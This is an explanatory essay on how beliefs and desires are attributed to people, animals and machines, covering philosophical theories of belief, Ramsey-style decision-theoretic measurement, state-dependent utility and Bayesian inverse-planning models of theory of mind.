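# How we tell what another agent believes and knows: asking, watching and looking inside

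## Belief, knowledge and the evidence for them

A woman looks at the sky, takes an umbrella and goes out, and we say that she believes it will rain. People routinely attribute beliefs in this way to one another, to dogs and small children, and now to computer programs, and they rarely ask what justifies doing so. We inferred the woman's belief by watching her. We could also have asked her or, if physiology were advanced enough, examined her brain.

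An agent is any person, animal or machine whose beliefs are in question. *Asking* means inferring a belief from the agent's answers or reports. *Watching* means inferring it from other behaviour, such as choices, searches and looks. *Looking inside* means inferring it from measurements of the agent's internal states. Speech is also behaviour, but it deserves separate treatment. If the woman answers "it's going to rain", her words state what she believes, whereas carrying an umbrella only suggests it. It is also much easier for her to lie than to carry an umbrella all day.

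In *True Believers* (1981), Daniel Dennett describes two pictures of belief and says he thinks it is a mistake to suppose we must choose between them. On the first, having a belief is like having a virus. Either you believe there is milk in the fridge or you don't, and if you do, that is a plain fact about you that must consist in some physical state of your brain. Looking inside therefore seems able to settle the question, since a physiologist who knew enough could establish what you believe even if you kept silent or lied. On the second picture, having a belief is more like having style or talent, and whether you have it depends partly on what the person asking is interested in. Much of the disagreement about evidence for belief goes back to these two pictures.

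### The basic terms

A *proposition* is what a sentence says, and it is true or false. "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express one proposition because they mean the same (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Belief*, 2006). To *believe* a proposition is to take it to be true. Mandelbaum and Ballarini's *Belief* (2025) gives nearly the same definition, with examples ranging from arithmetic to the capital of New Jersey. Philosophers use "believe" more widely than everyday English does, without suggesting doubt or requiring the believer to be thinking about the matter. The woman still believes that it will rain while she reads the newspaper on the bus.

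The *content* of a belief is the proposition believed, here that it will rain. People can have different attitudes to the same content. The woman expects rain, but a farmer may hope for it and a bride may dread it. Anyone who attributes a belief therefore has to get both the attitude and the content right. Belief also differs from hope in how it can go wrong, since if the day stays dry, the woman has made a mistake but the farmer is only disappointed.

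A *degree of belief* measures how strongly someone believes a proposition, from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). The standard way to define this number is with a bet. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a certain restaurant is open and nothing if it is closed. The ticket is worth p × $1 + (1 − p) × $0, or p dollars, to someone whose degree of belief that the restaurant is open is p. A person who thinks the restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has p = 3(1 − p), so p = 0.75, and should pay up to 75 cents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some define the number by what the person would pay and others by what the person should pay. The difference matters for evidence because only what a person would pay is a fact about behaviour.

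How a person's degree of belief in something relates to simply believing it is unsettled. Someone with one ticket in a large fair lottery may have a degree of belief of 0.9999 that it will lose and still regard the matter as open. The same person believes without reservation that her son is at school, though her degree of belief in that is lower. If this description is right, believing something cannot just be having a degree of belief in it above some threshold.

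*Knowledge* requires more than belief. People can know only what is true, so if the rain holds off, the woman did not know that it would rain, however sure she was. A true belief is not enough either. If she had formed her belief by tossing a coin and it then rained, she would only have made a lucky guess. The traditional analysis adds that the belief must be justified. Edmund Gettier criticised this analysis in 1963, and most accounts since then are attempts to repair it.

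Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that "know" is a capacity verb, used of people who can get something right, while "believe" is a tendency verb, used of people who are prone to act and react in certain ways. Hence we ask how someone knows a thing but why they believe it. In his example, a skater who believes the ice is dangerously thin warns others, skates warily and answers questions just as a skater who knows it does. He may even claim to know it, until someone asks how he found out. His behaviour can therefore be ample evidence that he believes the ice is thin without showing whether he knows it.

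### Belief as a pattern: dispositionalism

Whether anyone can read a belief from behaviour depends on what believing is. Ryle's skater is also the classic illustration of *dispositionalism*, the view that to believe something is to be disposed to act, speak and react in fitting ways. A disposition concerns what would happen in suitable conditions, so the skater still believes the ice is thin while he sleeps, just as salt is still soluble while it is dry. In Ryle's description, to believe the ice is thin is to be disposed to tell oneself and others so, to object when someone denies it and to draw conclusions from it, but also to keep to the edge, to shudder and to picture the accident. The proposition unites these responses, since one cannot describe any of them without mentioning thin ice.

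On this view the belief is the pattern itself, so an observer who sees the skater keep close to the bank and hears him call out a warning is observing samples of the belief, not clues to something hidden behind his behaviour. Watching and asking are then much alike, because a sincere answer is one more manifestation of the pattern.

*Beliefs as inner causes* (Curry, 2018) shows that Ryle can accept that beliefs explain what people do. In its example, a niece freely confesses a misdeed to her mother because she believes that her mother loves her unconditionally. Ryle can say that she would not have confessed without the belief, but he denies that saying this posits a part of some inner mechanism that produced the confession. Instead, it places the confession in a pattern that includes feeling safe with her mother and telling her most things. *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind* (Dennett, 2002)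 offers a comparison with banking, where a customer can know everything worth knowing about bank balances, and even be a financial genius, without any idea of the machinery the bank uses to keep track of them.

The older versions of the view ran into trouble over people whose beliefs do not show. What anyone does with a belief depends on what else she believes and wants, so no single act goes with the belief in rain. A paralysed person may do nothing at all. A Muscovite who thought in 1937 that Stalin's purges were wrong would have taken care to behave like someone who thought them right. The dispositionalist can answer that he would have spoken up in a freer country, but such conditions multiply. (This may be less damaging than it looks: plenty of respectable generalisations in physics also hold only when other things are equal.)

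Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, responds by including dispositions to have experiences and draw inferences as well as dispositions to behave, so the Muscovite has his belief partly through the disapproval he privately feels. Schwitzgebel (2013), in *A Dispositional Approach to the Attitudes*, adds that a person need only match, to an appropriate degree, the pattern that ordinary people regard as characteristic of the belief. Since matching comes in degrees, there are "in-between" cases. For example, a man might sincerely tell every caller that his office has moved but drive to the old building most mornings. Neither saying that he believes the office has moved nor denying it is quite right. Schwitzgebel counts his account's ability to describe such people as an advantage over rival theories. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional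 stereotypes*, reply that his improvements do not succeed.

The wider list counts feelings and silent inferences as part of belief, so no one else can observe everything that a belief consists in.

### Belief as an inner state: representationalism

*Representationalism* is the view that to believe something is to have an inner state that carries its content and plays the right causal role. Its best-known defender, Jerry Fodor, held that these states are sentences in a language of thought, a code in the brain that all humans share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the idea with an imaginary robot that has stored, in its machine language, the sentence "the chemical formula for water is H2O". The stored sentence counts as a belief only if the robot can retrieve it when asked what water is made of, combine it with other sentences to reach conclusions, and use it to work out how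 to get what it wants. Philosophers say, metaphorically, that a representation with this role is in the "belief box".

Fodor assumed that "overt behavior comes at the end of a causal chain" of unobservable mental events (quoted in Curry). If so, carrying an umbrella is an effect from which we infer a probable mental cause, as a doctor infers an illness from a rash. Examining that cause directly could, in principle, overturn even an excellent inference.

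An imaginary alien shows how strict representationalism differs from Ryle's dispositionalism. Rudolfo settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan who groans at missed field goals, but nobody knows what is inside his head. A dispositionalist can say at once that he believes a field goal is worth three points. A strict representationalist can say only that he very probably does, because the answer depends on what is inside him.

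Fodor's main argument that believers have such structured inner states starts from the range of human thought. Anyone who can think that Mengzi repudiated Gaozi can normally think that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi, and there is no evident limit to the new things a person can come to believe. Inner representations built from parts that can be rearranged would explain both facts. This is good support for structure of some kind, but weaker support for the view that the representations are sentences, since the parts of a map can be rearranged too.

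Representationalism has difficulty explaining why people seem to believe far more than they could have stored. Anyone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. Representationalists usually answer that a belief may be implicit, provided that the believer can quickly derive it from one that is stored. This answer does not work for a chess program that Dennett discussed. Its many specific strategies lead it to bring its queen out early in almost every game, yet the instruction "get the queen out early" is neither stored in the program nor quickly derivable from what is. Few would say that the program has a belief, but a person could be built the same way. If representationalists then attribute a belief to anyone who behaves as if they hold it, regardless of what is stored, their view differs little from its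 rivals.

### Belief as the best interpretation: the intentional stance

*Interpretationism* is the view that an agent has the beliefs and desires that best explain and predict its behaviour as rational. Donald Davidson reached it by asking how someone could make sense of a complete stranger's speech, the problem of radical interpretation. Dennett reached it by asking how we predict things. Sometimes we use physics, as when a cook foresees what will happen to a pot left on the burner; Dennett calls this the physical stance. Sometimes we rely on what a thing is for. One can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, simply by assuming that it works as its makers intended, and this is the design stance. With people, neither gets us far. We adopt the *intentional stance*, which Dennett sets out as a procedure:

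1. Treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

Then one checks the prediction against what the system does. A good record of success is all the confirmation that the attributions can have.

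For the second step, Dennett's rule is to attribute to the agent every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience so far has made available. This attributes slightly too many beliefs, because people forget things. It also leaves out false beliefs, which need a separate explanation. For example, a man's false belief that there is a snake on the barstool rests on his true beliefs that he seems to see one, that he is in a bar, and that the stool is a yard away. The error must have a source, such as an illusion or a lie, but it arises among true beliefs, and Dennett concludes that any believer's beliefs are mostly true. For desires, one starts with a familiar list that includes survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. For rationality, one starts by assuming that the agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs and never contradicts itself, then weakens that assumption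 as the case requires.

Dennett defends this method, crude as it sounds, by pointing to how well it works. In his example, Mrs Gardner answers the telephone, asks whether the caller is coming home early and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells the caller to pick up a bottle of wine and drive carefully. Any listener can predict that within the hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them holding a bottle. A Martian who knew all of physics but nothing about beliefs could make the same prediction only by calculating the course of every vehicle on the way. The method is less good at predicting details. It seldom identifies a chess player's next move, though it often narrows the many legal moves to half a dozen worth considering.

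Dennett counts something as a believer only if treating it as a rational agent lets us predict behaviour we couldn't already predict. Without this condition, anything would count. We could predict that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. But we already knew it would stay put, and made up the belief and desire to fit.

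The thermostat is a harder case. We can say that it switches off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room is warm enough, and this yields correct predictions. Dennett does not rule it out as a believer, but he points out how little the attribution amounts to. We might credit the thermostat with half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, but it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same mechanism, connected to other equipment, would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Its behaviour supports attributing to it only the beliefs that something is too far one way or the other and that a certain action will correct it.

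Dennett then imagines giving the thermostat richer connections to the world. It gets an eye that can pick out shivering occupants, an ear so that people can tell it they are cold, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is cold. It also chooses the fuel, buys from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs, and fewer interpretations fit everything it does. Eventually only one interpretation is left for practical purposes, though never in principle, and then we say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this particular room. Dennett insists that nothing magical happens along the way. The difference between people and thermostats is one of degree, though a very large one.

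*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* accepts Dennett's general approach but sets a stricter test for belief, which it calls a unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different stimuli, and no single chemical or mechanical explanation covers just those episodes. We see what they have in common only when we say that the animal wanted food and did what it thought would provide some. An ordinary thermostat fails this test because one simple mechanism accounts for everything it does. If we want to draw a line at all, this seems the better place, because it keeps Dennett's point about richness and explains why the engineer loses nothing by dropping the talk of belief.

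Dennett argues that beliefs are more than a shortcut for observers who can't predict behavior from physics alone. A Martian who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers without mentioning beliefs would, he says, still miss something real. There are indefinitely many ways to order 500 shares of General Motors, using different movements, words and people, and the market responds to them all in almost the same way. A physical description of the particular movements doesn't reveal what those orders have in common. We can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, which predicts behavior by attributing beliefs and desires, but our choice doesn't determine how well it would work.

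### When an attribution is mistaken

Suppose the woman was taking her umbrella to be mended. She expects sunshine, says so, and has hung out the washing. On every theory, we were wrong to think she believed it would rain, but each explains the error differently. The dispositionalist says that we mistook a single act for a pattern she does not have, since she is not inclined to bring the washing in and a dry afternoon will not surprise her. For Dennett, a different set of beliefs and desires predicts her behaviour better. The representationalist says that we inferred the wrong cause of her action, because she has no inner representation that it will rain that functions as a belief.

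The theories disagree about whether someone can lack a belief that fits all their actual and possible behaviour. Suppose everything Rudolfo does, and everything he would do, fits the belief that a field goal is worth three points. On the representational view, he could still lack that belief if nothing in him carries its content. Dennett's view rules this out. Schwitzgebel's leaves a little room for it, because someone might behave exactly as a believer would but lack the feelings and private inferences that go with the belief.

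They disagree again about people whose conduct is mixed, such as the man who drives to his old office. Schwitzgebel thinks it is inaccurate to say simply that such a person has the belief, or simply that he lacks it. Dennett holds that in cases of self-deception and apparent contradiction there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs the person has, and that two schemes of interpretation may do equally well. In a later remark quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, he allows that "there can always be a tie for first". An interpreter may then choose either scheme, but would be wrong to insist that it alone is correct. A stronger realist would reply that the person does have a definite set of beliefs and that the method has failed to find them.

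Looking inside an agent may not decide between Dennett's account of belief and representationalism. Dennett denies that an inner state could be a representation apart from its role in regulating what the system does. He thinks some version of the language of thought will probably prove true, but he regards it as a separate empirical claim that could fail without casting doubt on whether people have beliefs. On his account, a physiologist who labelled some state of a woman's brain "rain" would have had to settle the label by watching her. Representationalists need not accept that, but they too require more than a label. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) includes among Fodor's conditions that a representation must help cause behaviour. Meeting that condition would not be enough to show belief, because a farmer who hopes for rain presumably also has a representation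 of it, and his hope affects what he does. The physiologist would still have to show that the woman reasons and plans on the assumption that it will rain.

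## Inferring belief from what an agent chooses

We usually see only what an agent does, and an action depends on what the agent wants as well as what it believes. A woman takes an umbrella because she thinks it will rain and would rather stay dry. Someone who also expects rain but enjoys getting wet leaves the umbrella behind. Peter Geach raised this objection to Ryle's dispositionalism in 1957, and in *Perceiving*, published the same year, Roderick Chisholm showed how hard it is to answer.

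Chisholm asked whether anyone could define a mental attitude without using words for other mental attitudes. He chose expectation because it looked the easiest to define. Suppose Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. We might define this as a bodily state that meeting her would fulfil and missing her would disrupt, where disruption is something like surprise or shock. This definition can fail if Jones meets his aunt but takes her for a stranger, or if he thinks the railway station is the bus terminal and is surprised to see her there. It can also fail if he doesn't care enough to look for her, or if something he wants more turns up. To exclude these cases, the definition has to mention what Jones believes, seeks and wants, so it still relies on words for other mental attitudes.

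One belief and one want are not enough to determine how someone acts either. R. B. Braithwaite had suggested that a person believes a proposition if he acts in a way that would tend to satisfy his wants were the proposition true. Chisholm replied with the example of people who have gone over Niagara Falls. They correctly believed that the water at the bottom is deep, and they wanted to survive, yet some of them acted in ways that did nothing to help them survive. Presumably they also had false beliefs, for instance about barrels.

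Chisholm's argument is about defining belief, and he allows that some simple expectancies of animals and infants might be definable. An observer who only wants evidence of belief doesn't have to separate it from desire, provided she has some way to find out both. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, calls the guiding idea triangular: an animal does what it thinks will produce what it wants, so an observer can infer its beliefs from its behaviour only if she knows its desires, and its desires only if she knows its beliefs.

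### What the umbrella shows

Let p be the woman's degree of belief that it will rain, h the harm to her of getting wet and c the cost to her of carrying an umbrella, and suppose that the umbrella would keep her completely dry. If she carries it, she loses c whatever the weather. If she leaves it at home, she risks losing h, and her expected loss is p × h. She therefore carries it when

p × h > c, or equivalently p > c/h.

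Suppose two women each leave home with an umbrella. One believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain, and carrying an umbrella is half as bad for her as getting soaked, so her c/h is 0.5. The other believes it only to degree 0.2, but she dreads getting wet, and her c/h is 0.1. A neighbour who sees either of them leave learns that her degree of belief exceeds her c/h, but unless he knows that ratio, he cannot tell whether she expects rain.

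He can learn more by offering her money. Suppose he finds the smallest payment for which she will leave the umbrella behind, and he already knows what carrying it costs her in dollars. The payment equals p × h − c, so he can work out p × h. But a belief of 0.6 and a harm of $10 give the same product as a belief of 0.3 and a harm of $20, so he still needs another way to separate her belief from her desire.

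### Ramsey's measurement

Frank Ramsey proposed a way to do this in "Truth and Probability", an essay he wrote in 1926. He assumed that people choose the option with the highest *expected utility*. Utility measures how much an agent wants an outcome, and the expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by how strongly the agent believes it will happen. Ramsey's method first uses choices in which the beliefs cancel out to measure utilities, then uses those utilities to measure other beliefs.

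He starts with a proposition whose truth does not matter to the agent in itself, which he calls *ethically neutral*, though the term has nothing to do with morality. For most people, the proposition that a coin tossed in the next room landed heads is ethically neutral, but it may not be for someone who takes heads as an omen.

The observer then checks that the agent believes this proposition, here that a coin landed heads, to degree one half. Suppose she would rather have an opera ticket than an old bus timetable. The observer offers her a choice between two gambles. The first gives her the ticket if the coin landed heads and the timetable if it landed tails, and the second does the reverse. She would choose the first if she thought heads more likely and the second if she thought tails more likely, so if she is indifferent, she believes to degree one half that the coin landed heads. To establish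 this, the observer needs to know which prize she prefers, but not by how much.

The observer can now use the coin to measure how much she wants things. He assigns the timetable a utility of 0 and the ticket a utility of 10; these numbers are arbitrary, like the freezing and boiling points on a thermometer. Any prize that she finds exactly as good as an even gamble between the ticket and the timetable has a utility of 5. A prize as good as an even gamble between *that* prize and the timetable has a utility of 2.5, and by continuing to halve the intervals he can measure the utility of anything she might want as precisely as he likes. More generally, if she is indifferent between "a if heads, d if tails" and "b if heads, c if tails", then u(a) + u(d) = u(b) + u(c), where u stands for utility. The difference in utility between a and b therefore equals the difference between c and d.

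Suppose that a certain novel comes out at 3. To measure her degree of belief in rain, the observer looks for a gamble on rain that she finds exactly as good as some prize for certain. Say she is indifferent between the novel and "the opera ticket if it rains, the timetable if not". Writing a for the certain prize, b for the prize if it rains and c for the prize if it does not, we have

u(a) = p × u(b) + (1 − p) × u(c),

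and so

p = (u(a) − u(c)) / (u(b) − u(c)) = (3 − 0) / (10 − 0) = 0.3.

The arbitrary choice of scale makes no difference. Converting the utilities as one converts Celsius to Fahrenheit changes them from 3, 10 and 0 to 37.4, 50 and 32, but (37.4 − 32)/(50 − 32) is still 0.3. Ramsey also required that the answer be the same whichever prizes the observer uses. If these three prizes give 0.3 and another three give 0.5, then either she is not choosing as the theory assumes or the prizes are not what the observer takes them to be.

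Ramsey's method yields a number, whereas the umbrella yielded only an inequality with an unknown on one side. The method relies heavily on the assumption that she maximises expected utility, because without it we can't infer anything definite about her beliefs or wants from her indifference between two gambles. It also needs an ethically neutral proposition. Critics have often questioned that notion, and Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* offers a new *representation theorem* in Ramsey's spirit that avoids it. Such a theorem proves that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions can be described as maximising expected utility, with particular degrees of belief and utilities. She must also hold some beliefs before the measurement starts. If she suspects that the observer will not hand over the ticket, her choices will reflect a mixture of that suspicion and her opinion about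 the weather.

### When the outcome changes what the prizes are worth

Rain doesn't make an opera less enjoyable, but it can ruin a picnic. Had the prize been a picnic, the woman might have refused to bet on rain because rain would spoil her winnings, and an observer who overlooked this would have underestimated how strongly she expected it. Choosing a prize whose value doesn't depend on the weather avoids this error. But some events change the value of every prize. Utility is then *state-dependent*, meaning that how much the agent wants something depends on which state of the world is actual.

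Robert Aumann raised this problem in a letter to Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theorem is the best-known successor to Ramsey's. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) develops Aumann's example into four cases. Mr Smith is a surgeon whose wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. She wants to know how likely he thinks it is to succeed, so a decision theorist offers him bets on the result and tries to infer his degree of belief. Money is worth its face value to him if his wife lives. The cases differ in what it would be worth to him if she died.

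In one case, losing his wife would make a husband cautious, so that $x would be worth only the square root of x to him instead of x. He thinks she is equally likely to live or die. The theorist lets him place a sum either on her death or on a long shot, an event of probability 1/10 that can happen only if she lives. With $100 at stake, the long shot is worth 1/10 × 100 = 10 to him and the bet on her death is worth 1/2 × 10 = 5, so he takes the long shot. With $9 at stake, the long shot is worth 0.9 and the bet on her death 1.5, so he switches. On the usual reading of bets, his opinion about which event is more likely changes with the size of the prize. In another case, her death would make him an ascetic who finds every dollar a burden. He gives her death a probability of 1/3, but he would rather bet on something impossible. The theorist can detect the problem in both cases because the husband's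 choices violate Savage's conditions.

The other two cases satisfy every condition but still mislead the theorist about what Mr Smith believes. In the first, he thinks his wife's chances of living are even, but he would be so devastated by her death that money would mean nothing to him. He therefore gains nothing from a bet on her death, and Savage's method implies that he is certain she will live. (Baccelli also imagines an election expert who thinks a certain candidate will win, but who would regard the victory as such a disaster that no payoff could matter to her afterwards. Her bets would imply that she gives the candidate no chance.) In the second case, Mr Smith would only be downhearted if his wife died, and would enjoy everything half as much. He again thinks the chances are even, but a dollar is worth twice as much to him if she lives as it is if she dies, so he bets exactly as a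 man would who valued money equally in either event and gave her a 2/3 chance of living.

Suppose someone gives two states equal degrees of belief, 1/2 and 1/2, but a dollar is worth twice as much to her in state one. A dollar payable in state one adds 1/2 × 2 = 1 to her expected utility, and a dollar payable in state two adds 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. For someone with degrees of belief of 2/3 and 1/3 who values a dollar equally in both states, the figures are 2/3 and 1/3. Both people will therefore exchange one dollar in state one for two in state two, and they will agree about every bet anyone could offer. More generally, we can choose any positive number for each state, multiply the state's probability by it, divide the utilities in that state by it, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, without changing any choice. As in the umbrella example, where the product of belief and harm was fixed,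 the choices don't reveal belief separately from utility, even though this theory was supposed to separate the two.

Savage's theorem yields a unique set of degrees of belief only if we assume that utilities are the same in every state, a condition textbooks often omit. Baccelli concludes that, without that assumption, the choices show only that the agent gives some probability to any event on which the prizes make a difference to her, and never that she thinks one event more likely than another. He rejects the defence that the assumption is a harmless simplification, because simplifications normally approximate something we could check, and no choice could distinguish the downhearted husband from an optimist. He adds that insurance economists routinely let the value of money depend on a person's health. The criticism seems logically right, but for most practical purposes the assumption does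 no harm, since a dollar is worth about the same whether or not a particular restaurant is open. The assumption fails when people care deeply about the event itself, which is often when we most want to know what they believe.

Some theorists recover the agent's beliefs by adding a different kind of evidence. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, use the preferences that the agent would have if the states had stipulated probabilities. If the downhearted husband is asked to suppose that his wife has an even chance of living, he will say that a dollar if she lives is worth two if she dies. Because the question fixed the probabilities, this two-to-one ratio can only reflect what money is worth to him in each event. If his actual bets trade one dollar if she lives for six if she dies, then p/(1 − p) must be 6/2 = 3, so he believes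 to degree 0.75 that she will live.

*On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) points out that the 1983 system depends on an arbitrary auxiliary probability and so does not guarantee a unique answer. It develops a system of Karni and Schmeidler's that does. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) generalises that approach by giving the agent a second ranking, of lotteries whose tickets specify both a prize and a state, such as "your wife lives and you have $50". Ramsey's followers could use the same device and treat the wife's survival as part of the prize. But nobody can run such a lottery, so the theorist must ask Mr Smith how he would rank the tickets. Baccelli thinks that every complete solution needs preferences that go beyond choices. State-dependence also affects scoring rules, which pay people according to the accuracy of the probabilities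 they state, since the payment may be worth more in one state than in another.

### Wants, beliefs and bad reasoning

The agents so far have chosen well given what they believe and want. Real people forget things, misjudge odds and act on impulse, so the observer also doesn't know how rational the agent is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn without assuming anything about the agent's rationality. Their immediate concern is machines that try to infer what people want by watching them.

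One model describes a person with a reward function and a planner. The *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how much the person wants it. The *planner* is whatever turns those wants into behaviour, including every bias and limitation. Together they must produce the person's *policy*, a complete list of what she would do in each situation. The observer already knows the whole policy, so watching her further cannot help him. He still has to work out which planner and reward function produced it.

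Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner, the process that turns wants into a policy, that would produce the same policy whatever the person wants. A machine that guesses her wants wrongly may do great harm. Whatever it does on her behalf, she might have wants, consistent with all the evidence, for which the loss is at least half the greatest possible.

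Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation does not help us rule out such a planner, however contrived it seems. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate it. Three bad explanations are nearly as short as any explanation could be. In the first, the woman wants nothing and just happens to take umbrellas on certain days. In the second, she is perfectly rational and wants at each moment to do exactly what she does. In the third, she wants at each moment not to do what she does, and always chooses the worst action available. Each needs only a description of her policy and a few extra lines of code. Every correct explanation must generate the policy, so none can be much shorter.

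We can also reverse sensible explanations. Suppose the woman wants to stay dry and usually acts in ways that get her what she wants. Her behaviour fits equally well with the explanation that she wants to get soaked and usually acts in ways that defeat what she wants. A program needs only two minus signs to convert one explanation into the other, so simplicity can hardly distinguish them.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the bad ones. They argue that a sensible account has to state exactly how irrational people are, which takes a great deal of detail. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account must also reflect judgements about what counts as rational, which vary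 between cultures and can change when a person hears an argument. The policy contains neither these judgements nor the details of people's irrationality.

A fair reply to the conjecture is that if people really do act by applying a planner to a set of wants, the shortest program for generating their behaviour may describe the two separately. The bad explanations would then have to contain that program plus the extra lines, so the true explanation would be shorter. But it would be shorter by only a few lines, and a different programming language might reverse the result. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem is false for some contrived languages, and there is no settled definition of a reasonable one.

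Another reply is Dennett's requirement that an attribution help us predict behaviour. Saying that the woman wants to do whatever she does is like saying that the lectern wants to stay put, because we observed the behaviour first and then made up a want to fit it. This seems a good reason to dismiss the three bad explanations, but it does not rule out the explanation that the woman wants to get soaked and always acts against her own wants, which predicts just as much as the sensible one. To reject that explanation, we have to assume that people tend to do what serves their wants.

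Armstrong and Mindermann accept that some such assumption is needed, and call it *normative* because it concerns what counts as approximately rational and which wants are plausible. They do not think the position is hopeless, because people often agree about one another's wants and mistakes. Observation and simplicity alone cannot explain this agreement, so people must share assumptions of this kind. The theorem concerns wants, but the same trade-off affects beliefs, because the planner includes the agent's false beliefs. If a man walks into a downpour without the umbrella he owns, he may have thought it was dry, may not mind getting wet, or may have forgotten the umbrella.

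### Working backwards from a plan

Psychologists have tried to state these shared assumptions precisely enough to calculate with. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, proposed that people interpret actions by running the process of planning backwards, and Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, applied the idea to beliefs and desires together. Planning goes from what an agent believes and wants to what it does. *Inverse planning* uses Bayes' rule to go the other way:

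P(belief, desire | actions) ∝ P(actions | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire).

The last term is how plausible a combination of belief and desire was before the observer saw anything. The term before it is how likely an agent with that combination would be to act as this one did. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) gives the usual principle that the better an action is for the agent, the more likely the agent is to take it. A common formula makes the probability of an action proportional to e raised to the power of its utility. If carrying an umbrella is one unit better than leaving it behind, she carries it 73 per cent of the time, and if it is three units better, 95 per cent.

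We can apply this to the two women with umbrellas. If getting wet is a harm of 10 for both, carrying an umbrella is a burden of 5 for the woman who expects rain and 1 for the woman who dreads getting wet. Carrying is then better by 0.6 × 10 − 5 = 1 for the first woman and by 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 for the second. Each is 73 per cent likely to take her umbrella, so seeing an umbrella does not favour either interpretation. If the neighbour thought beforehand that women who dread the wet were four times as common as women who expect rain, he should still think so. Bayes' rule lets him state his prior assumptions and use them consistently, but those assumptions alone determine which interpretation he favours.

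Longer sequences of behaviour are more informative. In a task that Baker and his colleagues devised, a hungry student leaves home and can see a Korean food truck, but a wall hides a second parking space. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the wall, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he was hoping for the Mexican truck, which does not appear in the scene.

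We can use the model to reach the same conclusion with some invented figures. Suppose each of the three trucks is equally likely to be the student's favourite. A student who likes Korean food best would walk past the Korean truck to look round the wall 5 per cent of the time, and any other student 90 per cent. On finding the Lebanese truck, a student who likes Korean food best turns back 95 per cent of the time, one who prefers Lebanese food 5 per cent, and one who prefers Mexican food, and so must settle for something else, 50 per cent. Multiplying the figures for the two steps gives 0.0475 for Korean, 0.045 for Lebanese and 0.45 for Mexican, so the probability that Mexican is his favourite is 0.45/0.5425, or about 83 per cent. He must also have thought when he set out that the Mexican truck might be behind the wall, because otherwise he had no reason to look.

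The model in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) also infers what the actor has seen. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023), which runs its own model on the food trucks, reports that Baker's model closely matched human subjects' answers. This is good evidence about how people attribute beliefs, but it is not evidence that their attributions are correct, because the student is an animated figure and has no beliefs.

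The assumptions matter in more ordinary scenes too. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), participants considered two people with food such as a burrito, who might not share it, might divide it with a knife, or might both bite directly from it. One study, with 481 participants, varied how close the two people's relationship was and asked how much they wanted the food. A second, with 237, also asked about the physical demands of the action. The relationship changed what participants inferred about both. Observers interpret biting a friend's burrito differently from biting a stranger's, though the movement is the same, because they already have views about what people find unpleasant.

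Modellers also have to decide how mistaken an agent can be. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) starts with a general formula that follows goal, beliefs and world step by step, then assumes that the agent knows its environment perfectly, which makes the calculation much easier. The program lists every combination of goal and starting situation, gives each a weight, and multiplies that weight by the probability of each action as it happens. Under this assumption, the observer can be uncertain about what the agent believes only because he is uncertain about what is true, so he can never find that the agent is mistaken.

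### Bennett's ways of narrowing the choice

Bennett approaches the same problem through the study of animals. He deliberately leaves speech aside because he thinks we can recognise something as language only after we have found out some of what the speaker thinks and wants. He gives the example of an animal that screams when it sees an eagle. Someone might say that the animal wants to eat the eagle and thinks the scream will kill it. This explanation is absurd, but it fits the behaviour, so we need a principled reason to reject it.

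Bennett offers two constraints on attributing beliefs and desires. First, we must connect an agent's beliefs to its surroundings through a theory of what it can detect, which we can test separately. Second, an animal's basic desires stay fairly constant, apart from changes with a known cause, such as a large meal, so the desires we attribute today must also fit what it does tomorrow. If basic desires shifted rapidly and without warning, nobody could predict or explain what the animal did, and Bennett thinks that evolution has prevented such animals from existing.

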